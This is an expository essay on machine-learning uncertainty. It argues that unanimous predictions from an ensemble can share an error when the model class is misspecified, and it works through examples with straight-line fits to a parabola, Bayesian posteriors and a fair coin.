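# Why Agreement Within an Ensemble Does Not Show That Its Answer Is Correct

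## What an ensemble's agreement measures

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models that make predictions for the same task. For example, five classifiers that each label the same handwritten digit form an ensemble with five members. Averaging the members' predictions usually gives better results than using a single member, and for a long time that was the main reason to build ensembles. Engineers now also use them to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. An ensemble's disagreement is the amount by which its members' predictions for one input differ. Engineers treat the prediction as doubtful when disagreement is high and as well founded when the members' predictions coincide.

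Comparing an ensemble's members with one another can only expose errors on which they differ. A shared error, which all members make in the same direction, produces no disagreement.

Shared errors are more likely than they may seem, because the members of an ensemble usually have a lot in common. A learning method can produce only some of the conceivable input-output rules, and the set of rules it can produce is called its hypothesis class. For a method that fits straight lines, the class is the set of straight lines. For a method that trains a neural network, it is the set of functions that training can reach by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The class also limits which answers are permitted. For example, a digit classifier must divide all its probability among the ten digits.

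There are several ways to make members from one class differ. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out what became the standard method for neural networks: start each network from different random weights, shuffle the training examples differently, and train the networks separately. They recommended five members as a default. An older technique, bagging, trains each member on examples drawn from the data with replacement, so that a member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging made their networks worse, so they gave every network all the data. In Bayesian statistics, a learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and raises or lowers it according to how well that hypothesis predicted the data. The resulting probabilities are the posterior, and a set of hypotheses drawn at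 random from it is also an ensemble.

Agreement within an ensemble can seem to show knowledge because networks with different starting points must all fit the training examples but can differ elsewhere. If they still agree on a new input, perhaps the training data determine the answer there. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes an idealized learner for which this reasoning is correct. The learner has noise-free data and discards every hypothesis that gets a training example wrong. If all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer to a new question, that answer is guaranteed to be correct, but only if the hypothesis class contains the true rule.

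An early experiment also supported this habit. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The combined prediction became less certain as they added networks to the ensemble. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

The usual way to quantify an ensemble's agreement starts with a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, as in the toss of a fair coin, and more knowledge does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half, as with the coin, but could find the right answer in a dictionary.

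For a classifier, the standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the classifier gives answer c the probability p(c), the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits when ten answers share it equally. Now take M members, with predictions p₁ to p_M, and let p̄ be their average. The uncertainty of the average splits into two parts:

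H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the members' average uncertainty, which people usually take as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the member, and it serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes I as the drop in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters, which for an ensemble means knowing which member to go by. If all the members predict the same thing, knowing this would not reduce the uncertainty, so I is zero.

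Suppose five digit classifiers each give "2" a probability of 0.98 and spread the remaining 0.02 evenly over the other nine digits. The top probability is each member's confidence, and each member's entropy is about 0.20 bits. The average prediction is identical to each member's, so its entropy is also about 0.20 bits, and the mutual information is exactly zero.

Suppose instead that each of the five members is certain of a different digit. Each member's prediction has zero entropy. Their average gives 0.2 to each of five digits, so the total uncertainty is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. All of it is mutual information, and five members cannot reach a higher value. If all five spread their probability evenly over the ten digits, the total uncertainty is 3.32 bits and the mutual information is zero again. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) considers three similar cases and concludes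 that mutual information measures only the dispersion between predictions.

The formula uses only the members' probabilities, not the true answer, so in the first example the mutual information is zero whether the picture is a 2, a badly written 7 or a boot. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) similarly proves that, under its own modified measure, identical predictions give zero epistemic uncertainty, whatever the prediction is and however many members make it.

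The same approach works for predictions of a quantity, such as a temperature, with variance in place of entropy. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) expresses the total variance as the sum of two parts, the average of the variances that the members predict and the variance of their central predictions around the ensemble's mean. The second part is the disagreement. It measures how far the members' predictions are from the ensemble's mean, but the true temperature may be far from that mean.

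### Three ways for a family of models to miss the truth

A hypothesis class is misspecified if it contains no rule that matches the truth on the inputs in question. The best-in-class hypothesis is the rule in the class that comes closest to the truth, but it may still be far off.

A class can be misspecified because its functions are too simple. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two groups of points and a new point to classify. Every straight boundary that separates the groups puts the new point on the positive side, so the vote is unanimous. When they also allow curved boundaries, some separate the groups equally well but put the new point on the negative side. The data and the question are the same, so the unanimity came from the restriction to straight boundaries. More data of the same kind don't help, because they bring the members closer to the best hypothesis in the class, and so closer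 to each other, whether or not that hypothesis is good.

One reply is that modern neural networks are too flexible for this to matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves write that, given other assumptions, the gap between the best hypothesis in the class and the truth essentially disappears for such methods. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about "sufficiently expressive" models. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber et al., 2023) observes that researchers tend to assume this implicitly when they use deep networks.

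The assumption can fail even when the network could in principle represent the truth. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that regularization, the constraints that training places on a network to stop it from memorizing noise, can bias every member in the same direction. They trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates sharply on one side, where the data have almost no noise. The members all smoothed over the oscillations, so they agreed with one another and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low there. The misfit appeared in the estimate of random noise instead. The relevant class is therefore the set of rules that training can reach, which may be much smaller than the set the architecture can express.

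A model class can also be misspecified because its list of answers omits the right one. *Distributional Uncertainty*, a blog post on image recognition, describes a hypothetical classifier with three permitted classes and a picture that belongs to a fourth. The classifier would get that picture wrong even with an enormous network and a billion training images. Fixing this requires changing the list, for instance by adding an "undefined" class and training on examples of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention a coin toss for which a third outcome, "invalid", becomes possible.

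The remaining kind of misfit can occur without misspecification. The class may contain the right rule, but the training data may not contain the information needed to identify it for the inputs the ensemble is now given. An input of a kind absent from the training data is called out-of-distribution. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a minimal example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit. At input 0 the label is a fair coin flip, independent of the bit. At input 1 the label equals the bit. All the training data come from input 0, and the question is about input 1. A single labeled example from input 1 would reveal the bit, but even a million more from input 0 would give no information about it.

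Young considers networks trained on many simulated problems of this sort, each with its own hidden bit. The best prediction for input 1 is fifty-fifty, which has a total uncertainty of one bit, and with enough training every member converges on it. Because the members then agree exactly, the standard formula attributes the whole bit to chance, even though a single observation would remove the uncertainty. In a noisier version, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout, but the estimate from ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end.

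Disagreement can also overstate uncertainty. Young also analyzes linear models with more weights than training examples, where the data leave the weights undetermined in some directions. In these models, the variance between members is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale therefore quadruples the variance, even though the data provide the same information.

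Results from larger systems are consistent with this. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five networks that predict how a scene will develop after a series of actions. When the actions came from a policy for the task, disagreement tracked prediction error fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.678 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation). When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027. Members can also agree where training data is scarce but not absent. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), on recognizing aircraft types, describes a type with so few training examples that every member consistently ranks it below a rival. Because the members agree, the mutual information is near zero where the shortage of data is worst.

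These misfits can occur together. For example, when digit classifiers are shown a picture of clothing, none of their possible answers is correct, and the picture resembles nothing in their training data.

### What "epistemic" includes

Researchers disagree about whether, when members agree on a wrong answer, the epistemic uncertainty is zero or only the estimate of it is. The disagreement is mostly about terminology.

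Epistemic uncertainty sometimes means uncertainty about which hypothesis in the chosen class is the right one. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) defines the posterior as the probability that a set of parameters matches those of the true model, and epistemic uncertainty vanishes once the true parameters are known. This assumes that the true model is in the class. If the same usage is applied to a class that lacks the true model, a learner with unlimited data can have no epistemic uncertainty and still be wrong. The misfit is then counted as aleatoric uncertainty, because more data of the same kind would not remove it.

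Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definition of epistemic uncertainty, or what the learner does not know, includes both "approximation uncertainty", about which hypothesis in the hypothesis class is best, and "model uncertainty", about whether the class is the right one. Under this definition, zero disagreement in an ensemble gives an estimate of zero for epistemic uncertainty, even though that uncertainty may be large. They concede that model uncertainty is very hard to measure because it would require comparing whole classes, which they do not consider feasible in practice.

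In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts), Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci collect these and other definitions and show that some contradict each other. Suppose a learner has narrowed a coin's probability of heads to either 0 or 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if defined by how many hypotheses remain. They would prefer that researchers name the source of an uncertainty and the task rather than argue over whether to call it aleatoric or epistemic.

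In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that mutual information is only an estimate of how far unlimited new data would reduce the model's uncertainty, and that it can be a poor one. They found large errors even in toy problems where the model class contained the truth and the Bayesian calculation was exact. Mutual information is still useful for choosing which examples to label next, and it did this better than total entropy in their comparison. But they write that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign that the model can be trusted, and that some check against the outside world is needed.

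The wider usage is better here, because someone who acts on an answer needs to know whether it is true, and knowing that it is the best of its class helps little. Under that usage, disagreement captures only part of epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds. This is sound advice against complacency, but it cannot be a strict rule, because Young's result on starting weights shows that disagreement can also exceed the true value. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that Jiménez and colleagues overreach, and that a model's spread can be trusted locally if it passes a suitable calibration test. But the paper also proves that a spread passing this test cannot encode the model's bias, or systematic error, which can be present even when disagreement is zero.

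### Agreement as evidence

Agreement is still evidence, and it supports an answer to the extent that the members would have been unlikely to agree on it if it were wrong.

An example with assumed figures shows how much turns on this. Take five digit classifiers, each of them right on 99% of digits. Assume first that their errors are independent and fall evenly on the nine wrong digits. The chance that all five pick the same wrong digit is

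9 × (0.01/9)⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about 1.5 times in 100 trillion. All five are right on about 95% of digits. Under these assumptions a unanimous verdict is as good as certain.

Now suppose that 1% of the inputs are not digits, and that the five classifiers agree on 30% of those. Any verdict on such an input is wrong. Out of 100,000 inputs, 99,000 are digits, and the five agree correctly on about 94,150 of them. They also agree on 300 of the 1,000 inputs that are not digits, so about 0.3% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong. A unanimous verdict is still more reliable than the verdict of a single classifier, which would be wrong on about 2% of all inputs. But although the classifiers are as accurate on digits as before, the error rate for unanimous verdicts is about 200 billion times the rate calculated by assuming independent errors.

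Adding members does little to reduce these errors. With ten classifiers instead of five and the same 30%, the share of wrong verdicts stays at about 0.3%, because those errors were never independent. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that highly correlated members produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. Using larger members may not help either. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2025) found that measured epistemic uncertainty collapses as models grow more complex, and suggests that a large network already behaves like an ensemble internally, so several large networks end up much alike.

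The mix of inputs matters far more. If one input in five is not a digit, about 7% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, with the same five classifiers and the same degree of agreement. Neither the share of non-digits nor the 30% rate of unanimous agreement on them can be worked out from the members' answers to digits. Estimating them requires finding out what kinds of input will arrive and testing the ensemble on non-digits to count how often it agrees.

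## A straight line fitted to a curve

The digit example used assumed rates because nobody can write down the true rule for reading handwriting. If the true function is a known curve and the models are straight lines, a short calculation gives both the models' disagreement and their error.

Suppose the true relationship is y = x². The training inputs are uniformly random between 0 and 1, and each measured y includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The hypothesis class is the set of all straight lines. The learning method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared error on the training data.

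With unlimited data, the slope of that line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. A least-squares line also passes through the average point, which here is x = 1/2, y = 1/3. The best-in-class hypothesis is therefore

y = x − 1/6.

This line is too high in the middle of the range (by 0.083 at x = 0.5) and too low at both ends (by 0.167). It crosses the curve near x = 0.21 and x = 0.79. Beyond the range of the data, the gap widens quickly. At x = 2, the line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4.

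Now take 10,000 training points and build an ensemble by bagging, with one line for each resampled version of the data. At x = 2 the members' predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.007, while their shared error is 2.17, about 300 times as large. At x = 0.5 the spread is about 0.001 and the error 0.083. The same calculation for other amounts of data gives:

| Training points | Spread at x = 0.5 | Error at x = 0.5 | Spread at x = 2 | Error at x = 2 |
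|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 2.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.083 | 0.0072 | 2.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00012 | 0.083 | 0.00072 | 2.17 |

Using a hundred times as much data makes the spread ten times smaller but does not change the error. Taking the spread at x = 2 as the likely size of the error therefore underestimates the error by a factor of 30 with 100 points and 3,000 with a million.

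The spread is somewhat better at ranking inputs by error. It is larger at x = 2 than at x = 0.5, because small differences in slope produce wider gaps between the members farther from the data. But within the range of the data, the ranking can be wrong. At x = 0.21, where the line crosses the curve and the error is zero, the spread is about 50% larger than at x = 0.5.

Bagging also produces more disagreement in this ensemble than varying only the random start, which is standard for neural networks. A dataset has only one least-squares line and training reaches it from any start, so members that differed only in their start would all make the same predictions.

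### Noise, bias and variance

The example is a case of a general result. Let f(x) be the true curve, f̂(x) the prediction of a model trained on one random dataset, and f̄(x) the average of such predictions over all the datasets that could have arisen. For a new measurement y at x, the expected squared error is

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²].

The three terms are the variance of the noise, the square of the bias, and the variance of the prediction. The formula comes from writing the error y − f̂ as (y − f) + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂), squaring it, and averaging. The cross terms average to zero because the noise in the new measurement is independent of the training data and the deviations of f̂ from its average cancel out.

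With 10,000 points, the terms at x = 0.5 are 0.01 for noise, 0.0069 for squared bias and 0.0000016 for variance. At x = 2, assuming the same noise, squared bias is 4.69 and variance is 0.00005.

An ensemble's disagreement at best estimates the last term. Estimating the bias requires information about f(x), which the members' predictions do not supply. Jiménez and colleagues use a version of the formula that also covers classifiers, replacing the squared difference with a measure of distance between probability distributions. The ensemble's estimate leaves out the bias in that version too.

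The members' disagreement becomes a good guide to their error once the bias is gone. Quadratics, y = a + bx + cx², include the true curve. When the members are quadratics fitted to the same 10,000 points, their spread at x = 2 is about 0.03, which is also the typical size of their error. They disagree with one another four times as much as the lines do, but they are about 70 times as accurate. Cubics also include the true curve, and their spread at x = 2 is about 0.17. The amount of disagreement at x = 2 therefore depends heavily on which class the analyst chose, even when the data are the same.

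### What a Bayesian learner concludes

For a Bayesian learner, the ensemble is a set of lines drawn from the posterior. If the learner knows the noise level, each data point multiplies the odds favoring the best line over one that is 0.01 higher everywhere by about 1.005 on average. After 10,000 points, the odds have typically grown by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The true curve fits the data better, but its probability stays at zero because it is not a line and so started at zero.

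The posterior therefore concentrates on the best-in-class hypothesis, the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average loss in log probability from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the truth when the data follow the truth. For lines with normally distributed noise of known size, the best-in-class hypothesis is the line with the smallest average squared error.

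Statisticians took some time to work out how generally this holds. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a set of hypotheses. If the set contains more than one, as it can when two hypotheses are equally wrong, the posterior may not settle down within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, studied smooth models with a finite number of parameters and a single closest hypothesis. If the prior gives some probability to the area around that hypothesis, and the data are sufficient to distinguish it from more distant ones, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*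 (2006), found the same kind of concentration in models with infinitely many parameters.

The posterior concentrates on the closest hypothesis only under certain conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual requirement, that the prior cover the neighborhood of that hypothesis, is not enough. A review, *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), describes simulations in which the posterior approached the best mixture of hypotheses instead of the best single one. Neither complication changes the result for the straight line, because its posterior has an exact formula.

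That formula also shows why the spread does not reveal that a straight line is the wrong model. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) gives the formula for lines with a known noise level. The posterior covariance of slope and intercept depends on the inputs, the noise level and the prior, but not on the measured values of y. The posterior is therefore exactly as narrow for points along a parabola as for points along a line.

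White and colleagues illustrated this by fitting straight lines to a noisy sine wave. As the number of points rose from 15 to 50 to 250, the posterior tightened around a line that could not follow the wave. In another test, they took 40 points from the curve y = 2xᵖ + 1 and raised the exponent p from near 1, where the curve is almost straight, toward 3. The fitted line shifted, but its uncertainty did not noticeably grow. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) concludes that more data generally cannot alleviate the problem. A poorly chosen prior is less serious in this respect because its influence fades as data accumulate.

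The posterior can also give the wrong uncertainty about where the best line lies. A 95% credible interval is a range to which the posterior gives a probability of 0.95. When the model is correct and the data are plentiful, such intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that this guarantee fails under misspecification, even if the target is only the closest hypothesis. The intervals are centered correctly but can have the wrong width.

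In the line example with 10,000 points, the posterior standard deviation at x = 2 is 0.0053, but the fitted line's value there has a standard deviation of 0.0072 across datasets, because the misfit adds scatter that the model does not account for. A 95% credible interval at that point contains the best line's value in about 85% of repeated experiments and essentially never contains the true value.

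The discrepancy can be much larger. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes measurements have a standard deviation of 1. Its 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only about 49% of the time if the real standard deviation is 3, and more than 99.9% of the time if it is 0.5. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) also notes that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

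That paper compares ways of choosing a "learning rate", an exponent below 1 that reduces the weight of each data point and so widens the posterior. This can correct the coverage of the best line, but it does not change the distance between the best line and the curve. For any fixed learning rate, the widened posterior also still shrinks as data accumulate. An analyst with 10,000 points would have to count each one as roughly 1/2,000 of a point for two posterior standard deviations at x = 0.5 to cover the error of 0.083, and would need to know that error beforehand to choose the fraction.

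### Networks flexible enough to fit the curve

Few people would fit a straight line to these data today, and the example may seem to have little to do with networks that can approximate almost any continuous function.

Jiménez and colleagues divide the bias into two parts. Approximation error is the distance from the truth to the best rule in the class, and it vanishes for flexible networks. Estimation bias is the systematic distance from that best rule to the rules training produces on average. Limited data and regularization cause this bias even in flexible networks. Stronger regularization also makes the trained networks more alike, so it can raise the bias while lowering the disagreement.

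Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) name two further causes in *DEUP*. Computation is limited, so training often stops before the network has fitted everything it could. The usual training algorithm also favors some functions over others, in ways researchers do not fully understand.

The oscillating curve on which Jiménez and colleagues trained their ensemble has a hard part and an easy part:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise,

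where x lies between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of x². Between x = 0 and x = 0.4 the curve goes through more than seven full oscillations, and there is almost no noise. Above 0.4 it falls smoothly, but the noise is heavy. They drew x from a distribution that favors high values, so fewer than one point in five lands in the hard part.

The ensemble had ten members, each with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and separate outputs for the expected value and the noise. The members shared an error in the hard part, and this error went into the noise estimate because such networks estimate noise from the size of their own errors. On average, the estimated variance equals the true noise variance plus the squared error in the predicted value.

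The same would happen to the straight line. A line with an adjustable noise level at each x would estimate a noise variance of 0.0169 at x = 0.5, where the true variance is 0.01. This does little harm when predicting the next measurement, since a 95% range around the line's prediction would still contain about 96% of new measurements at that point. But labelling the extra variance as noise is harmful because an engineer who believes the label has no reason to look for a better model.

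An ensemble trained on one dataset also misses the variance that comes from the choice of dataset. To measure this, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the known function and trained ten networks with different random starts on each. They call these 200 networks a reference distribution. Its variance combines the variation between starts on the same dataset with the variation between datasets after averaging over starts. The ten-member ensemble captured only the variation between starts. With 100 training points, its average variance was 0.007, against 0.041 for the reference distribution. With 500 points, the figures were 0.004 and 0.013.

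Even the reference distribution does not reveal the bias. Its 200 networks were also far from the true curve in the hard region, and they agreed more closely as the datasets grew. The ten-member ensemble deviated from the true curve by an average of 0.147 with 100 points and 0.100 with 500. Both deviations were larger than the typical disagreement between members, which was 0.084 and 0.063 respectively (taking square roots of the variances). Unlike the straight line's error, the ensemble's deviation shrank with more data.

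Some of that error was unavoidable. The curve completes more than four of its oscillations below x = 0.05, where a dataset of 500 points has only six or seven, too few for any learning method to trace the curve. But a method that measured lack of knowledge would give high uncertainty there, whereas the ensemble gave low uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues saw similar problems on a real dataset, which they split into 100 parts of 12,067 observations, with five networks for each part.

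*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* reports more favorable results for ensembles on variance. Across several classification tasks, random starts and data shuffling accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty, and resampling the data added less. This suggests that an ordinary ensemble captures most of the variance. The share evidently depends on the problem, since it is zero for straight lines and was about a sixth for the oscillating curve with 100 points. The paper's theory also assumes that the model class contains the true function, so its results do not cover bias.

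If networks are made flexible enough to avoid a shared error, so many different rules may fit the data that the networks never come to agree. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, agree that overly restrictive classes produce "confidently wrong" posteriors. But they also studied two-layer Bayesian networks that grow in proportion to their training data. When the prior was restricted to settings that all fit the training data about equally well, the spread of predictions did not shrink as the networks and data grew, and in their examples it increased.

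### Checks that look at the fit

If comparing members with one another does not reveal a shared error, the alternative is to compare their predictions with measurements. The simplest way is to look at residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values, on data the models did not train on.

For the straight line, 100 held-out points are usually enough to reveal the poor fit. About 20 of them fall between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, where the measured values are on average 0.08 below the line. Noise alone would typically shift the average of 20 residuals by about 0.022, less than a third of that gap. Near the two ends, the residuals are positive. This pattern indicates that the model is misspecified, and White and colleagues also list asymmetric residuals as a sign of misspecification.

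A single overall score may not reveal the misfit. The typical residual is 0.125, where a perfect model would have 0.1, but an analyst who does not know the noise level cannot tell that 0.125 is too high. The average residual does not reveal the misfit either, because least squares makes that average zero on the training data, and it stays near zero on new data from the same range.

One more formal version of this check, for Bayesian models, is the posterior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates datasets from the fitted model and sees whether the real data look unusual among them. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks are too lenient when they reuse the data the model was fitted to. Held-out data fix this, but they are hard to set aside when measurements depend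 strongly on one another, as neighboring seismic readings do.

Lahlou and colleagues automate the comparison by training a second model to predict the first one's expected loss, using its errors on points outside the training set. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the excess risk, which is the expected loss at x minus the loss that even a perfect predictor would have there. For squared error this is (f(x) − f̂(x))², so it includes the bias. To get the excess risk, the user subtracts an estimate of the noise from the second model's prediction. Without that estimate, the prediction is only an upper bound on the excess risk. When a learner keeps collecting data, each new point can serve as a test before it joins the training set.

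In their illustration, the first model is a Gaussian process, a flexible method that produces a curve with an error band. They fitted it to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2, and the band did not contain the true function in the gap between those ranges. When they added five more points and refitted the model, the band shrank to almost nothing everywhere. A second model trained on the original errors gave more reasonable estimates and showed where the first model needed more data.

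For the straight line at x = 0.5, this method would give an expected squared error of 0.0169. Subtracting the true noise variance of 0.01 leaves 0.0069, the square of 0.083. But if the noise variance is estimated from the line itself, it already includes the misfit, and the subtraction leaves nothing. Repeated measurements at the same x would give an estimate that excludes the misfit, because their scatter around their own average does not depend on the line.

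### Posteriors that stay spread out

Another remedy changes the way the learner spreads probability over hypotheses, so that misfit does produce disagreement. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from a known way of writing Bayes' rule as an optimization problem. Let Q be a distribution over hypotheses and p(yᵢ) the probability that a hypothesis drawn from Q gives to data point i. The ordinary posterior is the Q that minimizes

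−Σ E_Q[log p(yᵢ)] + KL(Q, prior),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior. With log probability as the score, the predictively oriented posterior minimizes

−Σ log E_Q[p(yᵢ)] + KL(Q, prior).

The new version changes only the order of the logarithm and the average. The ordinary version scores each hypothesis separately and then averages the scores, so with enough data it is best to put all the weight on the highest-scoring hypothesis. The new version averages the predictions first and then scores the result. If different hypotheses suit different parts of the data, a mixture of them scores better than any one, and the posterior stays spread out no matter how much data arrives. If the true rule is in the class, the posterior still concentrates on it.

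For the straight line, a simplified calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. It assumes that the noise is fixed at its true level of 0.1 and that the lines differ only in height, with the heights normally distributed. With plenty of data, the best standard deviation for the heights is 0.075. That is close to the actual error of 0.083 at x = 0.5, and about 60 times the spread of the bagged lines with 10,000 points.

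McLatchie and colleagues found the same contrast in real data on 5,988 putts by professional golfers. They modeled the chance of success as a simple S-shaped function of distance. The ordinary posterior concentrated on one curve, but the predictively oriented one did not. White and colleagues fitted lines to a parabola and likewise found that the new posterior was wide enough to cover the data, while the ordinary one was not.

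This method can miss errors too. McLatchie and colleagues call misspecification trivial when no mixture of hypotheses predicts better than the best single one. In that case, nothing keeps the posterior spread out, even though the class is wrong. They prove that the predictions are calibrated in the long run if some mixture reproduces the truth exactly, and say that otherwise the predictions generally will not be calibrated.

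An adjustable noise level can also defeat it. In the simplified calculation above, a normal spread of heights and a larger noise level give exactly the same predictions. If the model's noise level can increase, it can again absorb the misfit, and the lines can agree.

Liu and colleagues test whether a model is wrong by comparing its ordinary posterior with the predictively oriented one. If the two make clearly different predictions, the model is probably wrong. The test detected misspecification in several toy regressions, working better on larger datasets and worse on models with many parameters. They also simulated a seismic survey with 16 sensors and gave the model wrong sensor positions. The two posteriors, which were almost identical with the correct positions, then differed visibly. The ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors but, contrary to expectation, wider than the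 other in the center of the map.

### The error at x = 2

Each of these remedies can detect the error at x = 0.5. Residuals show it most directly. The error predictor needs an independent noise estimate, and the predictively oriented posterior needs a noise level that cannot increase to account for the misfit.

No check based on data between 0 and 1 can measure the line's error at x = 2. The true curve could be x² everywhere, or it could follow x² up to x = 1 and then bend to join the line y = x − 1/6 before x = 2. Measurements between 0 and 1 would have the same distribution in both cases, so any check based on them would give the same results. Yet the line's error at x = 2 would be 2.17 in the first case and zero in the second.

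The remedies can still help indirectly. A clear misfit between 0 and 1 is a reason to distrust the line elsewhere. The predictively oriented posterior is also wider at x = 2 than at x = 0.5 if slopes may vary along with heights. Under the same normal assumption as before, its standard deviation at x = 2 is roughly 0.3, which is far more than 0.007 but only about a seventh of the error. Lahlou and colleagues give their error predictor the local density of the training data as an input, which could flag x = 2 as unfamiliar, but x = 2 would be just as unfamiliar if the line were right.

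Fitting quadratics instead of lines would remove the error in the first world but create one in the second. Choosing between lines and quadratics requires either a measurement at x = 2 or knowledge of why y depends on x, such as a physical law that holds beyond the measured range. In the first world, a single measurement at x = 2 would be enough to rule out the line, because it would be near 4, more than 20 noise standard deviations above the line's prediction.

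## Two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin, and evolutionary trees

One straight line fits the parabola best, so every large dataset leads to nearly the same line. If two wrong hypotheses fit equally well, a Bayesian learner still becomes almost certain of one of them, but which one depends on chance.

Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin and allows only two hypotheses: the chance of heads is 40%, or it is 60%. Each starts with a probability of one half. Every head multiplies the odds in favor of 60% by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. After h heads and t tails, the log-odds are therefore

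ln [P(60%) / P(40%)] = (h − t) ln 1.5,

where ln 1.5 is about 0.405. For one hypothesis to have more than 99% probability, the odds must exceed 99 to 1, which takes a difference of at least 12 between heads and tails (for an even number of tosses). After 100 tosses, the difference has a standard deviation of 10, and it reaches 12 in one direction or the other in about 27% of datasets. After 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation is 100, and the difference reaches 12 in about 91% of datasets. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analyze the same coin, and their figures imply 73% after 1,000 tosses and 99% after a million.

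A dataset of 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails is an ordinary result for a fair coin. With this data, the odds in favor of 60% over 40% are 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. An ensemble of a million hypotheses drawn from this posterior would almost certainly be unanimous for 60%. If 100 of the heads had been tails, the ensemble would have been just as unanimous for 40%.

### Why the odds become extreme

Each toss of a fair coin moves the log-odds up or down by 0.405 with equal probability. The log-odds stay at zero on average, but their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The typical gap in fit per toss shrinks, to about 0.004 after 10,000 tosses. But Bayes' rule uses the total gap, and the total needed for 99% probability is 4.6 however many tosses there are. That threshold would be appropriate if one of the hypotheses were true, but here the gap is entirely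 noise, and the learner counts it as evidence for one side.

But if the class also includes the true value, 50%, each toss raises the log-odds of 50% over 60% by 0.0204 on average. After 10,000 tosses the total averages 204, with a standard deviation of only 20, because the average grows in proportion to the number of tosses and the standard deviation only with its square root. In the dataset with 5,050 heads, the log-odds of 50% over 60% are 184. The learner would end up favoring 50% even if it had given that value a prior probability of one in a trillion.

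A learner who allows every value between 0 and 1 also does well. With 10,000 tosses, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.005, equal to the typical error of the observed share of heads.

The learner with two hypotheses could detect the problem by comparing the winning hypothesis with the data. If the chance of heads were 60%, 10,000 tosses would produce about 2,000 more heads than tails, with a standard deviation of 98. A surplus of 100 is 19 standard deviations below that. The posterior odds do not reflect this, because they depend only on how the two hypotheses compare with each other.

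### Near ties and other limits

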